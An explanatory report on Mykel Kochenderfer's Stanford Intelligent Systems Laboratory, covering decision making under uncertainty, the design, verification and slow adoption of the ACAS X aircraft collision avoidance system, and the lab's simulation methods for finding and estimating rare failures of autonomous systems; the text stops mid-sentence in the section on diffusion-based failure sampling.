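# Mykel Kochenderfer, the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory and the safety validation of autonomous systems

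## Who is Mykel Kochenderfer, and what does his laboratory study?

The Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL) is a research group in Stanford University's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Its members write algorithms that make decisions when information is poor and a mistake can kill people, such as when two aircraft approach each other or a van hides a pedestrian from a self-driving car. They also develop ways to test these algorithms before anyone depends on them. Mykel Kochenderfer, an associate professor in the department, directs the laboratory, which opened in January 2014. His best-known work, which predates the laboratory, is research on aircraft collision avoidance that led to ACAS X, a family of warning systems designed to replace the one larger airliners now carry.

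In *Designing Decision-Making Algorithms in an Uncertain World* (2022), an interview with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Kochenderfer gave reasons for leaving such decisions to a computer. People reason badly about rare events and about scenes where many things happen at once, he said, and no designer can anticipate every driving situation or every way a sensor might fail. An algorithm can consider a huge number of possibilities and weigh each by its probability. But he also warned that lives are at risk if such a system is put into use without proper checking.

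### Career and present posts

Kochenderfer earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford in 2003 and a doctorate in informatics at the University of Edinburgh in 2006, according to his Stanford University profile. He then worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that MIT runs for the US government, on collision avoidance and models of how aircraft move through airspace. He joined the Stanford faculty in 2013, according to Stanford HAI's profile *Mykel Kochenderfer*. He is a third-generation pilot.

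Besides running SISL, Kochenderfer is a senior fellow at HAI and has co-directed the Stanford Center for AI Safety since 2018. The Center is part of the School of Engineering, and its *Executive Overview* (2026) lists two other co-directors, the computer scientist Clark Barrett and the navigation researcher Grace Gao. Its remit is wider than SISL's and includes language models, governance and psychiatry. It is unrelated to the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, a nonprofit that published a widely signed statement on AI risk in 2023.

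Kochenderfer is one of the editors-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, an open-access journal founded in 1993. Stanford's pages call him "editor-in-chief", but the journal's *Editorial Team* page uses the plural, and the encyclopedia entry *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* lists J. Christopher Beck and Edith Elkind as the other editors in 2025.

On January 1, 2027, Kochenderfer also takes on a post outside engineering, as natural science co-director of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). The social science co-director is James Fearon, an expert on conflict between states. In Stanford FSI's announcement, *Mykel Kochenderfer to Join the Center for International Security and Cooperation* (2026), Kochenderfer traced his interest in the center to an undergraduate class on international security with Scott Sagan.

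### Decision making under uncertainty

The laboratory studies decision making under uncertainty. A decision-maker may be unsure of the present situation, the effects of its own actions, how others will respond, or whether its model of the world is right. The usual method for choosing an action in such cases comes from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences obey a few rules of consistency can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, and should then choose the action with the highest expected utility. Engineers often assign costs instead and choose the action with the lowest expected total, which is equivalent.

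Suppose, for example, that a neighbor looks after a houseplant for three days. The *state* each day is whether the plant's roots are moist or dry. The *actions* are watering it and leaving it alone. The *transition probabilities* describe how the state changes overnight. A watered plant is moist the next morning, a dry plant left alone stays dry, and a moist plant left alone dries out with probability 0.1. The *costs* are 5 for each day the roots are dry and 1 for each watering.

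This is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice in which each action changes the situation with known probabilities and carries a cost or reward. "Markov" means that the present state holds everything relevant to the future, so the neighbor need not remember last week. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state the decision-maker may meet. The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

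V(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here V(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s onward, C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in state s, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum is the average future cost over all the states the action might lead to. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant costs count for less. In a problem with a fixed end, like this one, it can be 1.

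The equation defines V in terms of itself, which looks circular, but the circle opens if one starts from the end. Dynamic programming computes the best policy by working backwards from the value of later situations to the value of earlier ones. On the last day watering is wasted effort, because any benefit arrives after the neighbor's turn is over. So a moist plant has value 0 and a dry one 5. Those two numbers give the values for day two, and day two's give day one's:

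| Day | Moist, leave | Moist, water | Dry, leave | Dry, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (last) | **0** | 1 | **5** | 6 |
| 2 | **0.5** | 1 | 10 | **6** |
| 1 | **1.05** | 1.5 | 11 | **6.5** |

The bold figures mark the lower-cost choice in each state. On the first two days, the best policy is to water a dry plant and leave a moist one. A neighbor who looked only at today's costs would never water, because watering costs 1 today and doesn't reduce costs until tomorrow.

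Now suppose, more realistically, that the neighbor cannot see the roots, only the surface of the soil. The problem becomes a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision-maker sees the situation only through imperfect measurements. What takes the place of the state is a *belief state*, a probability for each possible state given everything done and seen so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule updates the belief b:

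b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum gives the predicted probability of s′, and multiplying it by O(o | s′), the chance of seeing o if the state is now s′, corrects that prediction. (The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1.) Suppose the roots were certainly moist on day one and the neighbor left them alone, so the chance of dry roots on day two is 10 percent. Suppose also that the surface looks dry 80 percent of the time when the roots are dry and 20 percent when they are moist. A dry-looking surface then raises the chance of dry roots to about 31 percent, and a damp-looking one lowers it to about 3 percent.

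With these penalties, watering on day two is the better choice whenever the chance of dry roots is above one in nine. So the neighbor should water when that chance is 31 percent, even though the roots are probably moist. For the same reason, a collision avoidance system can be right to warn of a crash that probably won't happen.

The plant's belief state is a single number. A real problem may have millions of states, with a probability for each, which makes exact dynamic programming over all possible beliefs infeasible. Much of SISL's research is about good approximations. One is BetaZero, a planner by Robert Moss, Anthony Corso, Jef Caers and Kochenderfer. It searches forward from the current belief, guided by neural networks trained beforehand to estimate how good each belief is and which actions are worth considering. According to the abstract reproduced by Stanford HAI, it beat the leading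 POMDP solvers on a variety of tasks, and its test problems included the search for critical minerals. The mathematics depends little on what the states represent, and Kochenderfer's publications also cover wildfire surveillance, ambulance routing for stroke patients and the control of mechanical ventilators.

### Validation, verification and certification

A policy can be the best possible one for its model and still fail in the world, because the model was wrong. Three terms for checking a system come up constantly in this field, and people often blur them:

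- **Safety validation** means checking, by simulation or analysis, whether a system meets its safety requirements before deployment.
- **Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range.
- **Certification** is a regulator's formal finding that a system meets the required safety standard.

SISL works on the first two. A proof is stronger evidence than any number of successful test runs, but it covers only the model and the property that someone wrote down, and the computation it requires grows quickly. Corso's *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), a doctoral thesis from the laboratory, argues that formal techniques do not scale to large autonomous systems, while road tests and hand-written scenarios may miss failures that nobody foresaw. The thesis therefore treats the system as a black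 box and searches for disturbances in its surroundings that make it fail.

The laboratory has also worked on proofs. Kochenderfer and Kyle Julian, then one of its students, worked with Barrett, Guy Katz and David Dill to create Reluplex, an algorithm for proving properties of neural networks.

### Books, software and courses

SISL's textbooks probably reach more people than its papers. The first, Kochenderfer's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2015), appeared in a series from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Kochenderfer and Tim Wheeler followed it with *Algorithms for Optimization* (2019), and a bookseller lists a second edition for January 5, 2027. *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022), by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, has the fullest treatment of MDPs and POMDPs. It starts with probability and single decisions before moving on to sequences of decisions.

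That book has one chapter on validation. Kochenderfer thought the topic deserved its own book, so he wrote *Algorithms for Validation* with Sydney Katz, Corso and Moss. A preprint was out by May 2025, and JuliaCon (2025), a conference for users of the Julia programming language, pointed its audience to a free PDF. The print edition, MIT Press's *Algorithms for Validation* (2026), is a 442-page hardback that booksellers scheduled for about November 10, 2026.

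The Stanford course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems* covers the same material. Students learn to state what a system must do, then to look for failures by sampling, and finally to use formal methods. In Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), Kochenderfer called the course the first of its kind at the university. Katz teaches it in the winter quarter, and Kochenderfer teaches decision making under uncertainty in the autumn.

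The laboratory's best-known open-source tool is POMDPs.jl, a Julia package that Maxim Egorov, Zachary Sunberg, Kochenderfer and three others described in a 2017 paper. A user writes down a decision problem once and can then try many solvers on it. The documentation gives the solvers star ratings, the lowest of which means "not known to run". Other universities also use the package. According to a conference abstract by Sunberg, students at the University of Colorado Boulder use it for auto-graded assignments, one of which gives their planning algorithm 100 milliseconds to choose an action.

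### Who pays

The usual list of SISL's sponsors includes the Federal Aviation Administration, NASA, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the National Science Foundation, Bosch and SAP, but it circulates without a cited source and may not be accurate. Kochenderfer also won a 2017 Young Faculty Award from DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory's *Mykel John Kochenderfer*.

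The Stanford Center for AI Safety has separate and better-documented funding. It names Torc Robotics, Accenture, Ford, Siemens, Open Philanthropy, DARPA and the National Science Foundation among its backers, and sells corporate memberships for $50,000 to $300,000 a year. Members can ask that additional money they give support a particular professor's work, so some of it could reach SISL. Torc and Ford develop the kind of vehicles whose safety these researchers study, which is an obvious conflict of interest to watch for. The Center's rules offer some protection, because it shares all results of member-funded research with the public and any software it releases is open source.

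### Where its people went

Several of the laboratory's former members now run research groups. Zachary Sunberg finished a doctorate under Kochenderfer in 2018 and has been an assistant professor at the University of Colorado Boulder since January 2020. The university's *Meet Assistant Professor Zachary Sunberg* (2019) says his thesis work used POMDPs to let autonomous vehicles assess how safe an action is from their observations of the road and other drivers.

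Changliu Liu, a postdoctoral researcher at SISL in 2018, was first author of a long survey of algorithms for verifying neural networks, written with Barrett, Kochenderfer and others. She is now an associate professor at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the university's *Professor Changliu Liu*, she co-founded an international competition for neural network verification tools, which began in 2020.

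Katherine Driggs-Campbell was a postdoctoral researcher in Kochenderfer's department from June 2017 to December 2018. Her curriculum vitae (Driggs-Campbell, 2025) lists papers she co-wrote with him on imitating human drivers and on stress-testing autonomous vehicles. She has been on the faculty of the University of Illinois since 2019 and an associate professor since 2025.

Others went into business, including Corso, who stayed at Stanford as a postdoctoral researcher and executive director of the Center for AI Safety before co-founding Terra AI. Corso's *Bio* describes Terra AI's product as decision support for clean energy projects and for finding critical minerals. He and his colleagues had already tested BetaZero on the mineral search problem.

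Katz and Moss stayed closer to validation. Katz completed her doctorate in 2023, and her papers with Kochenderfer include work on verifying neural networks that steer by camera images. She is now chief technology officer of Valgo, which builds risk models for insuring autonomous machines. Moss, Valgo's chief executive, did his doctoral research on safe planning and on estimating how often a system fails. Before Stanford, he worked at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where he helped develop, optimize and validate ACAS X, according to the Stanford Center for AI Safety's *SAFE Annual Meeting 2026*.

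## How does ACAS X decide when to warn pilots, and is it in use?

ACAS X looks up its warnings in a table that a computer works out in advance by weighing the risk of a collision against the nuisance of an alert. TCAS II, the system larger airliners carry today, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. The method behind ACAS X dates from about 2010, but by mid-2026 no airline had put the system into service.

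### TCAS II and its limits

TCAS II is a last resort for when air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have both failed. Congress made it compulsory after a small plane hit an airliner over Cerritos, California, in 1986, and large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide now carry it. Midair collisions have become very rare. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) puts the rate for jet transports at about one per 100 million flight hours.

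TCAS II queries the transponders of nearby aircraft once a second and estimates where each one is. It extends its own aircraft's flight path and the other aircraft's in straight lines to predict when the two will be closest and how far apart they will be. If both the time and the distance are small, it issues a resolution advisory, a spoken command such as "climb, climb" with a vertical speed to hold. To choose the command, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilot responds after five seconds. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest vertical rate that gives enough separation.

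A straight line is only an aircraft's most likely path. Pilots may level off, turn or disobey TCAS, so its designers had to add many special rules. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS told one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crew told to climb obeyed a controller instead and descended too. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos argued in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012) that TCAS could have prevented the crash by reversing its command to the crew that was following it. Engineers later wrote a fix for that situation, but each new rule interacts with the old ones, which makes the logic hard to revise.

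TCAS II also raises many needless alarms. Kochenderfer and colleagues reported that in some situations more than 80 percent of its alerts come during normal procedures with no collision risk. Over four years of US monitoring, about half of all advisories involved aircraft intentionally passing 500 feet apart vertically, in sight of each other. Pilots who hear too many false alarms may stop following the advisories, and a needless climb can take an aircraft into the path of a third aircraft.

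### States, advisories and costs

At MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, proposed a different approach, which Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) extended in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*. Engineers describe how aircraft tend to move and how bad each outcome is, and a computer finds the best policy. In other words, they treat collision avoidance as a Markov decision process. The basic version describes an encounter with five variables:

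- the other aircraft's altitude relative to one's own
- one's own vertical speed
- the other aircraft's vertical speed
- the time left until the two lose horizontal separation
- the advisory now in force, if any, and the seconds left until the pilot acts on it

The computer needs a finite list of states, so the designers allowed 21 values each for the altitude and the two vertical speeds, 41 for the time and 23 for the advisory. These combine to give about 8.7 million states.

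In each state the system can stay silent or issue an advisory. The first advisory tells the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. Later advisories can raise that minimum to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse the direction. In the basic model the pilot takes exactly five seconds to act on a first advisory and three seconds on a later one. Otherwise both aircraft change vertical speed at random, usually by small amounts.

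The costs set the balance between safety and disruption:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near midair collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

In a near midair collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The negative cost in the last row is a small reward for ending an alert once the danger has passed.

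This hypothetical example counts only the collision and alert costs. Suppose the chance of a collision is 0.03 if the system stays silent and 0.005 if it alerts. Silence has an expected cost of 0.03, while alerting costs 0.005 plus 0.01 for the alert itself, or 0.015, so the system should alert. Now suppose the chances are 0.008 and 0.001. Silence costs 0.008 and alerting costs 0.011, so the system should stay silent, even though an alert would make a collision less likely. With these costs, the system should alert only if doing so cuts the chance of a collision by more than one in a hundred, which means the designers would accept up to 100 alerts to prevent one near midair collision.

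Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos wrote that they chose the costs "somewhat arbitrarily", and suggested adjusting them after seeing how the resulting policy behaves. A higher alert cost leads to fewer alerts but less safety. The computer can find the best policy for any set of costs, but people have to decide how many false alarms a prevented collision is worth.

### The table and its use in flight

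Dynamic programming starts at the moment the aircraft lose horizontal separation, when the cost depends only on whether their altitudes are too close. It then works backwards one second at a time to produce a table of the expected cost of each available action in each state. For the 2011 model, one ordinary processor core computed the table in less than a minute, and the table filled 263 megabytes. An aircraft only has to look up the numbers, which takes less than a millisecond. If the airspace changes, engineers can compute and load a new table without rewriting code.

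In one simulated encounter, the expected costs in the table were 0.012 for a descent, 0.013 for no alert and 0.020 for a climb, so the new logic commanded a descent. It later strengthened that command, and the aircraft passed 396 feet apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS commanded a climb and reversed it ten seconds later, and the aircraft passed only 94 feet apart vertically.

Some of the computed policy surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, it often delays the alert, because a few more seconds may show which one will end up higher, and an early command might send the pilot the wrong way. The basic policy also never issues a first alert in the last five seconds before a possible collision, because the model assumes that pilots take five seconds to respond, so a warning that late would not help. The table depends on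 every assumption in the model, including the wrong ones. When the designers changed the delay assumption so that the simulated pilot sometimes responded sooner, the policy did issue late alerts.

An aircraft never knows its exact state, because its sensors are noisy. The 2011 simulations assumed typical errors of 50 feet in distance and 10 degrees in bearing. So the software keeps a belief state, like the neighbor with the houseplant, and picks the action with the lowest average cost:

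best action = arg minₐ Σₛ b(s) J(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability of state s, and J(s, a) is the table's expected cost for taking action a in that state. Suppose the system assigns a 30 percent probability to the first situation in the example above and 70 percent to the second, where silence is better. The expected cost is then 0.0146 for silence and 0.0122 for alerting, so the system should alert, whereas it would stay silent if it considered only the most likely state.

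This shortcut, called QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will vanish at the next step. It does badly when an action is useful mainly for the information it brings, but a climb or descent hardly changes what the sensors can detect. The software handles turns similarly, by estimating a probability for each possible time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation and averaging over those times.

### Simulations against TCAS II

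Near midair collisions are too rare for recorded flights to show how often a system would prevent them. Lincoln Laboratory therefore used nine months of radar data to build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft approach each other. It covers features such as airspace class, aircraft type, speed, and changes in turn and climb rates. A computer can use the model to generate as many artificial encounters as a test needs.

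Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos compared the new logic with TCAS II in a million head-on encounters, with perfect sensors, and then in encounters drawn from the radar-based model, with realistic sensor errors:

| | Head-on: new logic | Head-on: TCAS II | Radar-based: new logic | Radar-based: TCAS II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near midair collisions per million encounters | 3 | 169 | 70 | 143 |
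| Alerts per 100 encounters | 69 | 99 | 20 | 50 |
| Strengthened advisories per 100 | 9 | 4 | 11 | 1 |
| Reversed advisories per 100 | 1 | 20 | 0.08 | 0.3 |

The head-on encounters, where the results look very strong, came from the same model that the designers had used to compute the table. The radar-based test is fairer. In that test, the new logic halved the risk with fewer than half the alerts, but it strengthened its advisories much more often, which gives pilots more second commands to follow.

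By 2012 the project had become ACAS X. Kochenderfer and colleagues tested it on encounter models, stress tests, simulated airport procedures and more than 100,000 recorded encounters that had set off TCAS alerts. They reported 47 percent less collision risk than with TCAS II and 40 percent fewer alerts. The improvement in absolute terms is smaller than it sounds, because TCAS II already removed about 91 percent of the risk of flying with no such system, and ACAS X removed about 95 percent. (They also wrote that ACAS X "improves safety by 54%", which appears to be a slip. Its risk was about 54 percent of TCAS II's.)

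On approaches to parallel runways, ACAS X gave over a third more alerts than TCAS II because the designers had not modeled those approaches. The developers had tuned the logic through six rounds of tests on the same kinds of data, so the overall figures may overstate its performance.

### The search for unsafe advice

Simulation can only sample encounters. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues checked every point in the table. The team, which included André Platzer, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out the positions and speeds from which following a given advisory is certain to prevent a near midair collision. They proved these "safe regions" correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof, and compared them with the advice in a version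 of ACAS X called run 13.

The comparison covered about 648.6 billion states. In about 15 billion of them (2.3 percent), the advice failed the test although another advisory would have passed, assuming a three-second pilot delay. The remaining 97.7 percent includes states where no available advisory passed, so it doesn't measure how often the advice was safe.

In one of the bad cases, an aircraft was climbing steeply towards another that was descending steeply from 1,200 feet above. Without an alert, they would have crossed in altitude well before they met. ACAS X issued a "do not climb" alert. A pilot who obeyed at once would have leveled off into the other aircraft's path, leading to a near midair collision about 20 seconds later. The researchers traced this mainly to the table's poor estimates of when the aircraft would meet, which the developers began improving.

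Many of the other failures were less serious. The analysis assumed that the pilot would follow the first advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can correct itself a few seconds later. Researchers replayed many of the bad cases in the full system, and a later advisory resolved the danger in many of them. In a 2016 follow-up, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues counted only states where a later correction might come too late. They found between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed the pilot would react. Some of those may be harmless, because the test is conservative. The ACAS X team had already found the "do not climb" problem in its own simulations and was addressing it in a later version.

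The proofs assume that sensors are perfect, neither aircraft turns, and the other aircraft holds a constant vertical speed. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer criticized such restrictions for limiting what earlier proofs could guarantee in real encounters, and developed an analysis that lets the other aircraft maneuver. The 2015 study also wasn't fully independent, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) paid for it and some of its authors worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which helped develop ACAS X. One advantage of these ties was that the findings went straight to the people who could change the table.

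### Who built it, and where adoption stands

Kochenderfer's research led to ACAS X, but many others turned it into a product. The FAA ran the program under Neal Suchy, and Lincoln Laboratory and the Applied Physics Laboratory did much of the engineering. Kochenderfer and colleagues credited Leslie Kaelbling, Tomás Lozano-Pérez and Selim Temizer of MIT with helping to develop the underlying ideas. RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe wrote the technical standards that manufacturers must meet.

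| Variant | Intended for | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Xa | Airliners and other aircraft that need TCAS II | Standard published in 2018; approved in Europe but not deployed |
| Xo | Special operations such as close parallel approaches, as an extension of Xa | Standard published with Xa's |
| Xu | Uncrewed aircraft | Standard published in 2020; one manufacturer plans certification in 2027 |
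| sXu | Small drones | Standard published in 2022 |
| Xr | Helicopters | Standard still unpublished in February; the same manufacturer aims for about 2029 |

The manufacturer is ACSS, which already makes TCAS equipment. Its product manager, Cam Morast, described ACAS X as adding sideways maneuvers in *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance*, a June 2026 article in the aviation magazine AIN. Variants such as Xu do add them, but Xa, like TCAS II, only tells pilots to change or hold their vertical speed.

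In 2015 Jeannin and colleagues expected ACAS X to enter service around 2020. It hasn't, mainly because almost nobody has to buy it. According to Morast, the FAA requires Xa only on airplanes with an entirely new type certificate, the approval for a new design. Airlines that buy new airplanes of an existing model, or an updated version of it, can keep TCAS II. Morast expects Xa to arrive between 2035 and 2040 if there is no new mandate.

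### The Washington collision and Congress

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. They were too low for TCAS II to give avoidance commands. After investigating the collision, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent the FAA a letter in February 2026. Among many recommendations, it asked the FAA to require ACAS X on newly built aircraft that must carry TCAS and to have existing ones retrofitted. It also asked for ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports, once a standard exists (NTSB, 2026).

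Replacing TCAS II with the current Xa would not have been enough, because Xa also suppresses alerts near the ground. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether Xa could safely alert at lower altitudes. If it can, the NTSB wants airlines to install the improved version.

Congress has concentrated on a different technology, ADS-B. An aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcasts its satellite-derived position about once a second. ADS-B In receives those broadcasts and shows nearby traffic to the pilot. It can sound an alert but, unlike TCAS II or ACAS X, it doesn't tell the pilot which way to go.

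Two rival bills covered both technologies. The ROTOR Act passed the Senate in December 2025 but failed in the House, which passed the ALERT Act in March 2026. AIN reported that both called for ACAS X, but the provisions it described would not have required the retrofit that the NTSB wanted. ROTOR would have made the FAA write an action plan for ACAS X, and ALERT would have set up a committee to consider whether more types of aircraft should have to carry Xa.

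On December 7, 2026, House and Senate negotiators announced a compromise under the ROTOR name. It requires ADS-B In and narrows the exemption that let military aircraft fly near busy airports without broadcasting their position, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The deadline is the end of 2031 (Daleo, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, 2026), and some aircraft may use portable receivers. Airlines can install ADS-B In and keep TCAS II, so this requirement alone won't make them adopt ACAS X. It is unclear whether the compromise kept either bill's provision on ACAS X.

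## How does the laboratory find rare failures and estimate their probability?

SISL's researchers mostly use simulation. They steer a simulator towards failures, then adjust their probability estimates to account for the steering. For some small neural networks, they have instead proved mathematically that certain errors cannot happen.

### Three tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the laboratory's standard account of the problem. A *system under test*, the vehicle, controller or model whose safety is in question, operates in a simulated environment. The tester can vary the *disturbances*, which are things outside the system's control, such as sensor noise or another aircraft's maneuvers. A probability model gives the likelihood of each disturbance. A failure is a violation of a safety requirement,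 such as a requirement that two aircraft never have a near midair collision.

Let x be a whole sequence of disturbances, one for each time step, and p(x) its probability. There are three tasks:

- **Falsification** means finding any x that makes the system fail.
- **Most-likely-failure analysis** means finding the failing x with the highest p(x).
- **Failure probability estimation** means adding up p(x) over every failing x.

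Falsification alone can be too easy. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into one's lane too late for any controller to avoid a crash. Engineers learn more from likely failures, and regulators also want to know how often failures will happen.

### Why plain simulation is slow

The obvious way to estimate a failure probability is to draw disturbances at random from the probability model, run n simulations and divide the number of failures by n. If the true probability is p, the typical relative error is about 1/√(np). To reduce that error to 10 percent, the tester needs about 100/p runs. When p is one in a million, that is 100 million runs.

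In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues ran a simulated lunar lander 2 billion times to collect a reference set of 1,000 failures. The lander missed its pad about 5.6 times in ten million attempts, and the runs took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

A test with no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure probability, p. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So three million clean runs show, with 95 percent confidence, that p is below about one in a million.

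### Importance sampling

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. The tester draws disturbances from a different distribution, q, that produces failures more often, and gives each failure a weight to make up for it:

estimated failure probability = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · fail(xᵢ)

Here fail(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 otherwise. If a disturbance is a thousand times more common under q than in reality, each failure it causes counts as a thousandth of a failure.

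Suppose a single disturbance follows the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the system fails whenever the disturbance exceeds 4.75. That happens about once in a million draws. If the draws come instead from a bell curve centered on 4.75, about half the runs fail. A failure just above 4.75 has a weight of about 1/79,000, and one at 5.25, which is rarer in reality, has a weight of about 1/850,000. The average converges on the true failure probability, and about 540 draws give the same 10 percent error that took 100 million draws from the original distribution.

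The estimate can be too low if q rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose the system also fails when the disturbance is below −4.75. The true failure probability is now two in a million, but the shifted bell curve produces a disturbance that low only about once in 10²¹ draws. The tester would get an estimate of one in a million, half the true value, and the usual error estimate would be as small as before.

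Something similar happens in more realistic tests. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the worst runs so far and samples from it. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) applied it to a car at an intersection, where it produced too few of some common types of collision and too many of a rare type.

One remedy is to take some of the draws from the realistic distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, showed that this keeps every weight below a fixed limit, which lets them calculate a guaranteed upper bound on the failure probability. The guarantee requires many runs when failures are very rare. If half the draws are realistic, their formula needs at least 17 million runs to show with 95 percent confidence that the probability is below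 one in a million, compared with three million runs without a failure for plain simulation.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set the search up as a Markov decision process in which the decision-maker is the tester, an algorithm that chooses disturbances. It works as follows:

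1. The simulator starts from a fixed situation, such as two aircraft on converging paths.
2. At each time step the tester picks a disturbance, and the system under test responds as it normally would.
3. The tester's reward for that step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances lower its score.
4. If the run ends in failure, the tester gets a large bonus. If not, it loses points in proportion to the miss distance, so a near miss scores better than a wide one.
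5. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves its choices by trial and error, uses the scores to pick better disturbances on the next run.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities ranks sequences in the same order as multiplying the probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the highest-scoring sequence is the most likely failure.

The FAA gave the team prototypes of ACAS X as compiled programs whose internal state the researchers could not see. Their tester therefore chose only the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always reproduce the same encounter, so the tester could return to a promising situation and try a different continuation.

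It searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulations for each, and found a near midair collision in 18 of them. In a separate set of 100 three-aircraft encounters, it found one in 25 of the encounters. Plain simulation found none on the two-aircraft problem with the same computing time.

Bad timing caused several of the two-aircraft failures. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot reacted, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting coordination messages and flew at the same vertical rate, so they gained no separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it for both TCAS and ACAS X.

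The team started from situations likely to lead to a near collision, and the tester then chose the worst maneuvers it could find, so the 18 percent is not a collision rate. The simulation also assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. An unsuccessful search doesn't show that an encounter is safe, since the tester may have missed a failure.

Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS II side by side, rewarding the tester when one failed and the other did not. In each direction, they searched 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best results from each. They found 28 near collisions with ACAS X that TCAS II avoided, and 39 the other way round. Many of these were variations on the same encounter, so it is better to compare the number of separate starting situations, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS II. In some of the ACAS X failures, its later alerts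 were harmful, and TCAS II did better because it had alerted earlier.

### Mapping the failures

Bayesian safety validation is designed for systems that are slow to run and report only success or failure. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues tested it on a neural network that finds the runway in camera images (*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, 2023). They used a flight simulator to produce the images, varying the aircraft's approach angle and distance from the runway.

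The method fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the chance of failure at every untested point and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. In each round, the algorithm runs the real detector at three new points: one where the prediction is uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one inside the predicted failure region. It then refits the model. At the end, it applies the model, which takes little compute to run, to a grid of 250,000 points and weights each point by its probability in normal operation.

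In 999 runs of the detector, the algorithm found 571 failures and estimated a failure probability of 0.0058. Plain simulation would have found about six failures in the same number of runs, and its estimate would typically have been off by around 40 percent. On three test problems with known answers, the algorithm's estimates were within 1 percent of the correct values.

The runway detector's true failure probability is unknown, however. The estimate comes from the fitted model, so it would miss any small failure region that contained none of the 999 runs. The study also used only two variables, and the fitting time grows with the cube of the number of runs. Xwing, the company developing the detector, funded the study and employed two of its four authors. They reported using the method to supplement the FAA certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

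Diffusion-based failure sampling handles many more variables. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples in small steps, and is best known for generating images. Delecki and colleagues trained one to generate disturbances. They simulated a batch of disturbances, measured how close each run came to failure, and retrained the model on the runs that came closest. They repeated this until the model generated disturbances that caused failures.

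Their hardest test was an autopilot that stops an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. They added noise to six sensor readings at each of 200 time steps, which gives 1,200 variables. To measure how well each method covered the range of possible failures, they calculated the share of failures from plain simulation that had a similar generated failure:

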